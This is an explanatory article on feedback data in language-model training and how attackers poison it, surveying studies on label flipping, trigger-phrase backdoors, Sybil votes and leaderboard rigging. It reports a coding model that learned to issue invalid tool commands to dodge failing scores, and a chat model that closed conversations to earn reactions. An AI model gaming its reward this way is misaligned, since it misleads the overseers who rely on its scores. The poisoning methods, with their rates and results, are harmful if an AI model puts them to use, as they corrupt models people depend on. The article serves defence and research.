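# Provenance and authentication of feedback signals in model training

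## What is a feedback signal, and what does its provenance tell you?

A feedback signal is any judgment of an AI model's output that developers use to train the model, such as a vote, a ranking, a score or a test result. Its provenance is the record of where that judgment came from and what has happened to it since. Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants, first learn to continue text by training on a very large amount of writing. Developers then use feedback to turn them into assistants that answer questions, decline some requests and write in a certain tone.

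Anyone who can supply or alter the feedback can influence how the finished model behaves. In feedback poisoning, an attacker uses this influence to make the model behave as they want. One defence is authentication, which means checking that feedback came from its stated source. This matters because much feedback comes from people the developers have never met.

### How feedback changes a model

Most methods start from a preference pair, which is two responses to one prompt with a label marking the better one. The rater may have given a finer judgment than the label records. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes an eight-point scale from early work at Anthropic, which the developers reduced to a two-way label before training. The label is also only relative, since both responses in a pair can be wrong.

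Training needs scores, and a pair gives only a comparison. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, bridges the gap. It assumes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a rater preferring one response depends on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

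Equal scores give even odds. A lead of one point gives the first response a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of two points gives it 88%. A reward model is usually a language model with an extra output that produces $r$. Developers adjust its parameters to make the labels they collected as probable as possible. It can then score responses that no person has read. Reinforcement learning pushes the chat model towards responses that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting version.

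Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can skip the separate reward model. The penalised training problem has a known best solution, and rearranging that solution expresses the score through the chat model's own probabilities. Apart from a term that cancels when one score is subtracted from another, $r(x,y)$ equals $\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ its starting version and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Call this quantity $s(y)$. Putting it into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a loss that applies to the chat model directly, with $y_c$ the chosen and $y_r$ the rejected response:

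$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(s(y_c) - s(y_r)\big)$$

Each step of direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. The step is largest when the model's current ranking of the pair disagrees with the label. This is sensible when the labels are correct, but it also gives a false label heavy weight when the model had already ranked the pair correctly.

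A thumbs-up rates a single answer without comparing it to another. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to train on such ratings, Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, named after two psychologists who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses against a reference point. The method needs only a mark of "desirable" or "undesirable" on each response, and it pushes desirable responses above a baseline and undesirable ones below it. On preference pairs split into single marked responses, KTO matched or beat DPO for models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters, and in some runs it matched DPO with up to 90% fewer desirable examples. Single votes are plentiful and cheap to collect, so the people whose judgments can train a model now include anyone with an account.

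Other models can also judge responses. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a language model reads two responses alongside a written principle and picks the one that fits it better. Training then uses that choice as it would a person's. By Lambert's figures for 2026, a human preference label costs a dollar or more and an AI label less than a cent. As a rule of thumb, he considers human labels noisy but with little systematic bias, and AI labels less noisy but more systematically biased.

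For mathematics and programming, developers can often replace a judge of quality with a program that compares the final answer with a known solution or runs the code against tests. Training then makes the model more likely to produce attempts like those that pass. The grader, meaning whatever assigns the score in training, can therefore be a person, a reward model, another language model or a short script.

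### The route of a thumbs-up

Suppose a user of a chat app presses thumbs-up under a response. A full record of that event would hold the prompt, the response, the vote, the user's account, the time and the version of the model that wrote the response. Two descriptions from Meta and one from Cursor, a maker of programming tools, cover much of the route such a record takes.

Users can falsify their feedback without special access, by pressing thumbs-up under an answer they know is bad. One person can do this at scale by using many accounts, which is called a Sybil attack. An intruder with a stolen password can vote in someone else's name. Votes are also scarce, which makes false ones matter more. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's assistant on heart-shaped "Love" reactions. Users left these on about 0.1% of its messages, so a modest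 number of false ones could make up a noticeable share.

The model also has some influence at this stage, because it writes the text that the user judges. Users often left Love reactions on farewells. When Han and colleagues heavily weighted predicted Love reactions in training, the share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the model sometimes closed conversations for no reason.

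The app sends the vote to the company's servers, which log it. Because the app runs on the user's device, whoever controls the device may be able to send a vote when nobody pressed the button. They may also be able to send a false time or model version if the server doesn't fill in those fields itself. Feedback can also come from actions other than voting. According to *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, software in Cursor's editor translates what programmers do into feedback, and a new version of the company's coding model can follow about five hours later. That leaves little time for a person to look into anything odd.

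The log then goes into storage, where the people likely to falsify it are insiders with write access to the database and intruders who have gained that access. Either could change an upvote to a downvote, add votes or delete them. The vote is one small field stored next to a long text, and changing it leaves the text unchanged. Cryptographic signatures and hashes are designed to expose such changes.

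The next step is filtering, which removes far more than most people would guess. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the pipeline behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Software first drops conversations that fail safety or privacy rules, then thins out similar prompts and adjusts the mix, for example by limiting each character to 3% of the conversations. These steps are legitimate, but the person who writes the rules decides whose feedback counts, and an insider could skew the data by changing a rule without editing any records. The privacy checks also keep identifying information out of later stages, and if a pipeline discards the link between feedback and an account, no one can use its data to trace who gave the feedback.

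Cursor used to discard training examples in which the model had issued an invalid command to one of its tools. The model learned to issue invalid commands when it was likely to fail a task, which let it avoid a bad score. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Nobody had altered any entry in the log, so a definition of falsification that covers only changes to records would miss this case.

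Filtered conversations may also go to paid raters, who answer questions about a response, rank alternatives or rewrite poor ones. A rater can submit answers without reading the response. The contractor that employs the raters has more opportunity to falsify data, and could pad a batch with invented labels or sell a language model's choices as human ones. Lambert describes contracts under which the raters' work arrives in weekly batches. The buyer depends on the contractor for any record of who made each judgment.

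Aggregation then turns many judgments into one scoring rule. Han and colleagues assembled a million examples, a tenth of them with a Love reaction, and trained a reward model to predict the reaction. At the natural rate of 0.1%, collecting a hundred thousand Love reactions would take about a hundred million messages. Each example contained up to ten turns of conversation, the last prompt, the response, and a one or a zero for whether the response received a Love reaction. The examples did not include the account, time or model version. Han and colleagues also left adversarial feedback in the data and relied on a separate safety reward to counteract it.

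After this step, the single vote survives only as a slight shift in the reward model's parameters. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model's parameters do not by default link back to the data that shaped them. An insider or intruder who can replace the reward model's file doesn't need to tamper with votes.

The last stage is the training batch. Nie and colleagues describe a step in which a chat model writes several candidate responses to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the best one enters the training set if its score clears a threshold. They used a predictor of thumbs-ups to help select responses, but they found user signals noisy even after extensive filtering and relied mainly on trained annotators' preferences. The original thumbs-up therefore influences the model through responses that the user never saw. At this stage, an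 engineer with access to the training job could change the scores, and so could the model if it runs on a machine where it can edit the tests that grade it.

### What a good record leaves open

Provenance usually takes the form of metadata, which is data kept alongside the data it describes. Feedback often comes with very little metadata. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that the datasets open to analysis typically contain the prompt, the candidate responses and a label for the preferred one. Those fields don't identify the rater, the date or the rater's instructions. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose makers released all their human preference data and their methods for collecting it.

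Even if the metadata were complete, whether the feedback deserves trust would depend on four properties, any of which can fail while the others hold.

Developers may not know who produced a label. For example, a rater might lend her login to an equally careful friend. He labels correctly without consulting anyone, and nobody changes his labels afterwards, so only the name on the record is false. This causes harm later, when the developers want to exclude the rater, pay her or ask her what she meant.

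Integrity means that nobody has changed, added or removed feedback since it was recorded. It can fail even when every remaining record is accurate. If an insider deletes every thumbs-down on answers about one company's products, each remaining vote is still a real user's honest, independent opinion, but the collection as a whole is badly misleading. More often, a breach of integrity also makes the feedback inaccurate, as when somebody swaps the label on a pair. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, show that in a simplified class of models trained with DPO, a swap shifts that pair's contribution to the update by $\beta v$, where $v$ is the difference between the numerical features of the two responses. The shift is the same whatever the model has learned so far. A swap therefore barely matters when the two responses are nearly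 identical, but can matter a good deal when they are very different. Experiments are needed to determine how much such changes affect a finished model.

Feedback can be inaccurate even without an attacker. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that raters often give an answer because they are asked for one, even when they have no opinion. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing data, the majority verdict on whether a response was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The two sets of verdicts can't both be right, though this doesn't prove that the new one is. Signing the labels would not have helped to choose between them.

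Independence is the property people most easily overlook. Suppose five raters in one room judge the same pair of responses. The first says aloud that the second response is better, and the other four agree without reading. The developers know who all five raters are, and the labels are correct and unaltered, but together they carry only as much information as one label. If the first rater had been wrong, all five labels would have been wrong, and their agreement would have looked like confirmation.

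Establishing where a piece of feedback came from and whether it has been altered requires different tools from deciding how much several agreeing pieces are worth. A thousand approving votes may come from a thousand people who each checked the answer, from one person with a thousand accounts, or from a thousand people who all trusted the same mistaken summary. Authentication can expose the person with a thousand accounts, but it can't distinguish the people who checked the answer from those who trusted the summary, because the record identifies both groups correctly. The same difficulty arises when a model's own claim comes back to it through several channels, such as a log, a memory file and another agent's report.

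## How much can false feedback change a model?

A few hundred false votes can lead a small language model to pick an invented fact over a true one when it has to choose between the two. Making the model state the invented fact in its own words is much harder. The damage also depends on how much of the training data the attacker controls. A user can vote on what the model writes. A paid rater, or an intruder with write access, can reverse the labels on preference pairs. Someone who publishes a dataset that developers download can write whole pairs, including the responses.

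In most of the experiments, researchers falsify a known share of a training set and train a model on it. They then measure the attack's success rate, which is how often the model does what the attacker wanted.

### Votes alone

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) tested what an attacker could do with only an ordinary user account. The attacker can choose the prompts and the votes, but the model writes every answer, so the attacker must get the model to produce a false statement before it can enter the training data. With suitable prompts, GPT-5 produced the attacker's text in 43% of attempts. The researchers used GPT-5 only for this check and did their training on smaller models, mainly Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters.

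Researchers trained the language model Zephyr on 2,000 rated responses using KTO, which learns from votes on individual responses. Of these, 1,800 came from a public dataset of ordinary feedback, and 200 promoted claims about an animal that doesn't exist. In tests before and after the attack, the model had to choose between a statement that treated the animal as real and one that did not. It chose the false statement 5% of the time before the attack, and 51% or 65% afterwards, depending on the version of the attack. Guessing would give about 50%, so in the 51% case the model had lost its preference for the true answer without clearly gaining one for the false answer.

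Full access to the training data made the attack far stronger. When the researchers wrote the poisoned examples directly, the model chose the falsehood 97% of the time and repeated it in 93% of open-ended answers. Its score on a short test of general knowledge fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%, so a developer who checked only general ability would not have noticed the attack.

Hillel and colleagues also used poisoned feedback to promote false financial news, such as a sudden crash in share prices. Before the attack, the model chose these false headlines 34% of the time, and the standard attack raised that to about 81%. They then varied the amounts of poisoned and clean feedback separately. A hundred poisoned examples were enough for a statistically significant effect. When they mixed those hundred with 10,000 clean examples, the model still chose the false headlines 73% of the time.

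Clean data therefore diluted the attack very little. The researchers suggest that the poisoned examples all push the model in the same direction, while ordinary feedback is about other things and rarely counteracts them. If they are right, a large dataset does little to protect a topic that few honest users ask about. However, the test used at most 10,000 clean examples, while the reward model that Meta trained on Love reactions used a million.

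The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With 1,000 to 5,000 examples, 10% to 40% of them poisoned, the model went back to its original answers about the invented animals and the false news. With 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, false content appeared in 16% of answers. The workshop poster for *LLM Hypnosis* gives lower figures for large amounts of data, 11% for the animals and 8% for the news. An attacker is unlikely to supply half of a real product's feedback, so these results are fairly reassuring about the risk of planting false facts.

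The results for code are less reassuring. In another test, the votes favoured programs that skip checking a website's security certificate, which lets an eavesdropper intercept the connection. With the standard 200 poisoned examples among 2,000, the model wrote this flaw into 60% of its open-ended solutions and chose it in 53% of forced choices. The researchers' explanation is that the model could already write the program both ways, so the votes only had to change which version it tended to produce. Describing the invented animal, by contrast, required it to override what it had already learned.

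When the model was trained with DPO instead of KTO, the same attack produced false choices in about 11% of questions and false content in 5% of open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues call the effects under the two methods comparable, but by their own figures the attack was several times weaker with DPO.

### Reversed labels

Most experiments with reversed labels are attempts to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a trigger phrase known to the attacker. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated a rater who wants the model to comply with any harmful request that includes the trigger. The rater can write prompts and label responses but can't write the responses. The researchers altered Anthropic's public preference data accordingly and trained Llama 2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters.

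Poisoning 0.5% of the data, or 212 conversations, was enough to corrupt the reward model. It normally scored the safer of two responses higher about 75% of the time, but after the poisoning this fell to 44% on prompts with the trigger. On prompts without the trigger, it stayed as accurate as before, even when the researchers poisoned 10% of the data.

The finished chat model was harder to change. The backdoor appeared in it only when Rando and Tramèr poisoned about 5% of the data, or 3% if they concentrated on a single harmful topic or trained for longer. Poisoning 5% meant corrupting roughly 2,100 conversations, which they thought might be impractical for a real attacker. Reinforcement learning can reward only what the chat model itself writes, so a corrupted reward model has few chances to reward a harmful response if the chat model almost never writes one.

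An attack on labels doesn't have to involve harmful content. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) reversed selected rankings so that the trained model wrote longer answers, which cost more to produce. The model's safety behaviour did not get worse, so a safety test would not have caught the change.

Later work suggests that tests of a single training stage understate the danger. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, also studied supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses before preference training begins. They used Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion to 8 billion parameters.

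Poisoned fine-tuning examples easily planted a backdoor, but later preference training on clean data reduced its success rate to almost zero. In DPO tests on the smallest model, reversed labels alone reached 100% success only when researchers reversed 2% of the pairs. With a reward model and reinforcement learning, reversed labels had almost no effect even at 5%.

The two attacks were far more effective together, though a developer who examined each stage separately would have judged both minor. Sanderson and colleagues poisoned 0.5% of the fine-tuning examples that teach the model to refuse harmful requests, or about 22 examples in a set of 24,500. Reversing at most 1% of the DPO pairs then brought the success rate close to 100%. The combination also reactivated the backdoor under reinforcement learning. The researchers conclude that clean preference training deactivates a backdoor without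 removing it, and that a few reversed labels can activate it again.

Rando and Tramèr's starting models had already been fine-tuned on the poisoned responses, which may partly explain why 5% was enough for them and not for Sanderson and colleagues. But Rando and Tramèr report that their attack also works without this, and the two teams measured success differently. Rando and Tramèr looked for a drop in the score that a clean reward model gave the responses, while Sanderson and colleagues inspected responses by hand and counted those that complied with the harmful request.

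All these attackers chose their labels at random or by simple rules. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) studied how much more an attacker could do by choosing each label carefully. They used the same simplified class of DPO models as in their work on defences. In these models, reversing a label shifts the training update by a fixed amount, so the attacker must find a small set of labels whose shifts add up to the required total.

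That total depends on the clean data. Let $g$ be the gradient of the clean training loss, evaluated at the model the attacker wants. It measures how strongly training on the clean data would move that model away again, and the reversed labels have to cancel it. A single reversal can contribute at most $2\beta$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the DPO penalty, so the attacker needs at least $\|g\|/(2\beta)$ reversals. Yang and colleagues also give a condition under which no choice of $K$ reversals can reach the target exactly:

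$$\|g\|^2 > B^2\big(K + \mu K(K-1)\big)$$

Here $B$ is the largest shift that any one reversal can cause, and $\mu$ measures how closely the directions of two shifts can line up, from 0 for right angles to 1 for parallel. The total shift from a hundred reversals can't exceed $10B$ if their shifts are at right angles to one another, but it can reach $100B$ if they're parallel. A dataset with many similar pairs therefore lets an attacker shift the model further than a varied one of the same size. This fits the suggestion by Hillel and colleagues that poisoned votes are powerful because they all push the model in the same direction.

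The accompanying experiments are small. On preference data taken from Reddit, the researchers' methods had to find 7 reversals among 50 pairs, or 10 among 401. In the smaller test they recovered all 7, and the model trained on the altered labels ended up about 19 times closer to the attacker's target than to the model trained on clean labels. But the researchers had chosen the reversals first and derived the target from them, so they knew a solution existed. The test shows that an attacker who can see the whole dataset can find an effective set of labels when there is one, but not how often a target the attacker cares about can be reached.

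### Pairs written by the attacker

Attackers who write the responses don't need the model to produce any. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) added pairs in which the preferred response praised or criticised a company or group, such as Coca-Cola or refugees. These pairs made up 1% of one public dataset and just under 5% of another. The researchers then trained FLAN-T5 XXL, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, for three rounds. In each round, the model wrote 32 responses to every prompt, and the researchers trained it on the one that scored highest on the reward model corrupted by the added pairs.

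Baumgärtner and colleagues tried 24 combinations of target, opinion and dataset. In 18, the intended opinion became more common over the rounds and reached at least 10% of the top-scoring responses. For ten of the twelve positive combinations, it appeared in response to at least 95% of prompts. Negative opinions were harder to plant, and five combinations never got above 3%. A model that praises a soft drink in nearly every answer would soon attract attention, and the researchers admit that the attack can be too aggressive.

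This attack also relied on using the poisoned responses to train both the reward model and, through supervised fine-tuning, the language model itself. When the researchers used a clean reward model to select among the same responses, it selected few that mentioned the target until most of the responses mentioned it.

*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for comparing models under poisoning attacks. In one task the attacker tries to insert particular content into answers, and in another the attacker tries to damage a quality such as helpfulness. Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) summarise its results in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* A small increase in the poisoned share of the training data could change a model's answers disproportionately, and variations of the trigger that had never appeared in training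 often activated the backdoor. A developer who found one trigger phrase and filtered it out might therefore leave the backdoor working.

A more recent experiment, described in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), had a less alarming outcome. Researchers poisoned 10% of the preference pairs in a DPO run, and the attack succeeded on 30% of test prompts for a Pythia model and 7% for a Qwen model. Yet both models had learned the false preference almost perfectly. The Qwen model gave the poisoned response a higher probability than its alternative in 1.3% of cases before training and 99.6% afterwards.

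The researchers' explanation is that DPO's loss depends on how the two responses in a pair compare, and a response can win that comparison while remaining very unlikely. For example, if training raises the poisoned response's probability from one in a million to one in ten thousand and pushes the alternative's below that, the model will rank the pair as the attacker wants but almost never write the poisoned response. A test of which response a model prefers can therefore greatly overstate how often users would see the poisoned response, and the same caution applies to the forced-choice results for invented facts.

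### A theorem that seems to disagree

In contrast to these experiments, one theoretical result seems to favour the defender. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) calculated how many pairs an attacker must add to a clean dataset to force a model to behave in a chosen way. Yang and colleagues describe this as proof that the attacker needs a large number of pairs, in proportion to the size of the clean dataset. That would conflict with an attack in which a hundred poisoned votes worked almost as well among 10,000 clean ones.

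The theorems prove less than this. The number that grows with the clean dataset is an upper bound, which means that so many pairs are enough. It doesn't follow that the attacker needs them all. For DPO, Nika and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of added pairs $n$:

$$n \ge 2\left\lceil \frac{\lambda}{2\xi}\big(\|\theta^\dagger - \theta_\mu\| - \sqrt{\epsilon'}\big)^2 \right\rceil - \bar{n}$$

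Here $\theta^\dagger$ is the attacker's target parameters, $\theta_\mu$ is the starting model's parameters, and the tolerance $\epsilon'$ is how close to the target counts as success. $\lambda$ is the strength of a term that keeps the parameters near their starting values, and $\xi$ is a constant of about 0.28. The size of the clean dataset, $\bar{n}$, is subtracted, so more clean data weakens the guarantee. If the first part of the formula comes to 5,000, then with 1,000 clean pairs the attacker must add at least 4,000. With 10,000 clean pairs the bound is negative and rules out nothing. In effect, the formula counts every clean pair as possible help to the attacker. In a later paper on defences, Yang and colleagues state the result more cautiously, saying only that a large poisoned set "may be needed".

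The attackers' goals also differ. Nika and colleagues consider an attacker who wants to fix the model's behaviour on every prompt. In the experiments, the attacker wants one false fact, one coding habit or one response to a secret phrase, and doesn't mind if the model otherwise behaves normally. The goal affects how much false data the attacker needs in the theorems, because that amount depends on the gradient of the clean loss near the attacker's target, as in the work on reversed labels. The gradient is a sum over all the clean pairs. It grows with the size of the dataset if most of them contradict the target, but if hardly any mention the invented animal or contain the trigger, extra clean data adds little that the attacker has to cancel.

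The theory also simplifies the model by assuming that each response has a fixed set of numerical features and that training adjusts only their weights. A neural network can change its features during training and may learn to treat a trigger as a special case. The theory further assumes that the attacker knows everything about the training setup and can construct a pair with any difference in features. This assumption makes attacks easier, so it can't explain why the experiments needed so little poison.

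Studies also disagree about which training method is safer. Nika and colleagues find that DPO resists better, relative to a reward model followed by reinforcement learning, the further the target lies from the starting model. Sanderson and colleagues observed the opposite. Reversed labels succeeded against DPO at 2% but failed against reinforcement learning at 5%. The likely reason is that Nika and colleagues' theory assumes reinforcement learning always finds the best behaviour for its reward model. In practice, the chat model has to produce the harmful responses by chance before training can reward them, and Rando and Tramèr found this the difficult part of their attack.

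### From simulated pipelines to real products

None of these experiments was run on a live product. The researchers placed the poisoned examples directly in the training set, whereas a company's pipeline may discard most of its feedback before training. Rando and Tramèr assumed that nobody checked the labels and that the reward model and reinforcement learning used the same prompts. Hillel and colleagues, who contacted major providers about the attack, note that commercial systems may have safeguards that outsiders can't evaluate. The success rates are therefore best read as estimates of what false feedback can do once it is in a training set.

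The models were also small, with at most 13 billion parameters, and many came from earlier generations. Rando and Tramèr found no difference in resistance between 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, but that range is too narrow to infer much about today's leading models. Abbas and colleagues cite work by Bowen and colleagues (2024) in which a model with 72 billion parameters learned hidden behaviours from poisoned data more easily than one with 1.5 billion. Those tests didn't involve preference feedback, but they suggest that larger models won't necessarily be unaffected by small amounts of poisoned data.

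Poison Fountain openly tries to poison AI training data, but through web pages rather than votes or ratings. The campaign, launched in January 2026, gives website owners faulty code to hide in their pages so that AI companies' crawlers will collect it, as Landymore (2026) reported in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*. Because it targets the web text from which models first learn, its success or failure would be weak evidence about the security of a feedback button.

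User feedback can also make a model worse without an attacker, as when OpenAI's GPT-4o became excessively flattering in 2025 after an update that drew partly on ordinary users' votes. To confirm an attack on a live feedback system, a developer would have to trace a change in the model to particular votes and show that the people who cast them meant to cause it.

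## How can a pipeline know who gave the feedback?

To trace an attack on a feedback system, a developer has to know who cast the votes, and account names aren't enough to establish that. One person may hold fifty accounts, and a person with a single account may paste every question into a chatbot and submit its answers. These problems need different checks, because proof that each account belongs to a different person doesn't show who or what made a particular judgment.

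### One party or many

Peer-to-peer systems, in which many computers share work, often protect themselves against faulty or hostile members by giving the same job to several of them. This protection fails if one participant secretly poses as several members, which is called a Sybil attack. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur showed that without a central authority such attacks are always possible, except under unrealistic assumptions, such as that all participants have equal resources.

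A company that collects feedback on its own product is a central authority, so it may be able to prevent Sybil attacks, but it has to make sure that each person gets only one identity. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, Douceur offered no way to do this, and in practice it takes a manual or in-person check, which can be slow and expensive. The authority must also detect and cancel lost or stolen identities.

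Most services settle for making extra identities costly. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), researchers from Google and several universities wrote the attacker's bill as a formula:

$$\text{cost} = \lceil N/m \rceil \, c_{\text{account}} + N \, c_{\text{action}} + c_{\text{setup}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of actions the attack needs, $m$ is the number the service allows per account, and the three costs are for each account, each action and the initial preparation. Requiring a phone number raises the cost of an account. A CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop automated programs, raises the cost of an action. A rate limit lowers $m$. If an attack needs 3,000 votes, cutting the limit from 100 votes per account to 10 raises the number of accounts the attacker needs from 30 to 300. But if accounts are free, 300 cost no more than 30, so a rate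 limit adds to the cost of accounts only if the check at sign-up makes each one cost something.

Suppose that 30 honest users prefer response A to response B, and one party uses 50 accounts to vote for B. B wins with 50 of 80 votes, or 62.5%. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these votes alone would score B above A by $\ln(50/30)$, or about 0.5 points. A limit of one vote per account would not change the result, because no account voted twice.

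Now suppose the company verifies everyone's identity and counts one vote per person. The attacker's 50 accounts then count as one vote, so A wins by 30 to 1 and its lead is $\ln 30$, or about 3.4 points. To win again, the attacker would need 31 verified identities, which are much harder to get than 31 email addresses.

A cap limits each person's weight, but it doesn't make anyone honest. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes preference training as an implicit vote, in which raters who understand how their judgments are combined may have a reason to misreport them. Thirty-one real people who agreed to vote for B would pass every identity check.

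### Votes on a public leaderboard

Researchers have studied vote manipulation most closely on Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena. A visitor to the site enters a prompt, sees responses from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site had collected more than 3 million votes on over 400 models by May 2025 (LMArena, 2025). It uses the votes to rank the models, and they have the same form as the preference pairs developers use in training.

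An attacker who wants to promote one model must first recognise its responses, since the site hides the names until after the vote. The researchers behind the cost formula identified most models' responses with more than 95% accuracy, using simple statistics about the wording. They then simulated attacks on a copy of the leaderboard built from about 1.7 million real votes. Moving a top-five model by one place took between 163 and 3,125 false votes, and raising the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127. Models near the bottom had fewer votes and were easier to move, and the lowest one tested rose four places with 381 false votes. The researchers estimated that the attack would have cost about $440 if the site had no defences.

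The attacker had to enter about 206,000 prompts to cast those 3,127 votes, because the site chooses the two models at random and the target seldom appears. A rate limit could restrict that much activity. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found that an attacker can waste far fewer prompts. The leaderboard fits all its scores together, so a vote between two other models can also shift the target's rank. By exploiting every match-up, they improved rankings with only hundreds of false votes. In one simulation they raised a model by 15 places, while about 27,000 ordinary votes raised it by one. A reward model also produces all its scores from one set of parameters, so false votes on some responses could affect the scores of others.

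Chatbot Arena already had bot protection, rate limits and a check for suspicious users, and it discarded votes when a response revealed the model's name. After the researchers reported the weakness in August 2024, it began adding logins and CAPTCHAs. The researchers also designed a test that compares a user's votes with those of typical users. The test caught a simulated attacker who voted at random whenever the target model was absent, but missed one who followed the public ranking in those cases. To catch the second attacker, the site could publish a slightly inaccurate ranking and look for users who follow its errors, but this would also give honest readers a less accurate ranking.

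Chatbot Arena told the researchers that it knew of no real attempts to manipulate its ranking. The researchers accept that no defence would stop an attacker rich enough to hire many real people.

### Ratings when identities are almost free

ERC-8004 is a standard for registries on public blockchains, where AI agents list themselves and anyone with a blockchain wallet can rate them. The ratings are meant to help agents decide whom to do business with, not to train a model, but they show what can happen to open feedback when a new identity costs almost nothing. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected about 155,000 ratings made on three blockchains between the registry's launch in early 2026 and 13 May.

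The registry's only safeguard is that it bars an agent's owner or operator from rating that agent, and they can evade this rule by opening another wallet. The median fee for a rating was 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two chains. Xiong and colleagues treated reviewers as probably one party if their wallets had received their first funds from the same source.

| Blockchain | Reviewers | Share flagged as Sybils | Rated agents with no ratings left after removal |
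|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 618 | 73.5% | 15.8% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 76 | 59.2% | 77.9% |
| Base | 3,073 | 90.6% | 86.8% |

A shared source of funds isn't proof, because an exchange that pays many unrelated customers from one address could create the same pattern. However, the largest groups also worked through long lists of agents, repeating the same scores and labels, which looks more like automation than customers' opinions. Among agents that still had ratings after the flagged ones were removed, the flagged ratings had raised the median agent's average by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

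At least 98.7% of ratings on each chain included neither proof of payment nor a link to a task, so nothing showed that the reviewer had used the agent. Xiong and colleagues recommend requiring such evidence, making influence more expensive as the stakes rise, and capping the weight of each funding source instead of each wallet. A chat company can verify use more easily than an open registry can, because its own servers record whether the conversation took place. It can also group accounts that share a payment card or a device, though this will sometimes treat members of one household as one person.

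### Person or machine

Developers often pay for human judgments because they want something other than a language model's opinion, but raters can save effort by asking a language model. In 2023 Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33% to 46% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, had used one to summarise a text. That figure became a common warning about paid raters, but it may not apply to rating, because summarising is a task that chatbots do well and many people find tedious.

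Identity problems vary greatly between platforms. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on Mechanical Turk and on Prolific, a platform that recruits people for research. They flagged participants who admitted using a language model or who left traces of copying and pasting. They flagged 8% of the 50 participants on Prolific and 83.7% of the 49 on Mechanical Turk. On Mechanical Turk, 40.8% of participants had closely related internet addresses, compared with none on Prolific. Some of those participants may have been working together or may have been the same person, so a pipeline can face both language model use and linked accounts at once.

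Both of those studies inferred the use of AI from indirect signs. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, observed it by matching the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with 712,930 submissions those workers had made between December 2022 and February 2026. About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT for a submission at least once, but it had contributed to only 1% of submissions, and 21 workers accounted for 64% of those AI-assisted submissions.

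The true rate could be higher or lower than 1%, because the workers all used ChatGPT every week, which probably raises the figure, but most also used other chatbots whose histories the researchers didn't see. The 1% is also an average over all kinds of studies, and workers used ChatGPT more often on longer and better-paid tasks, which may well include careful comparisons of two long responses. About 55% of the assisted submissions contained AI-written answers to subjective questions, such as what the worker preferred, which preference training is supposed to learn from people.

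### How well detection works

Most detection relies on text. In a survey reported in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from online workers said they had seen some written by language models. The sign they cited most often was an AI-like writing style, but judging style is subjective and can lead researchers to penalise honest workers. Xu and Malkin had two people judge the answers to their survey. The study's other signs also flagged 80% of the participants these judges suspected, but nobody knew for certain which answers came from a model.

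Such text-based methods cannot check a preference label, because a choice copied from a chatbot looks the same as any other. Sehgal and colleagues found that about half of the AI-assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other fixed-form answers, while Prolific's optional detector checks only open-ended ones. Researchers approved payment for 99.6% of the assisted submissions, including all 60 that broke an explicit ban on AI and had reached a payment decision.

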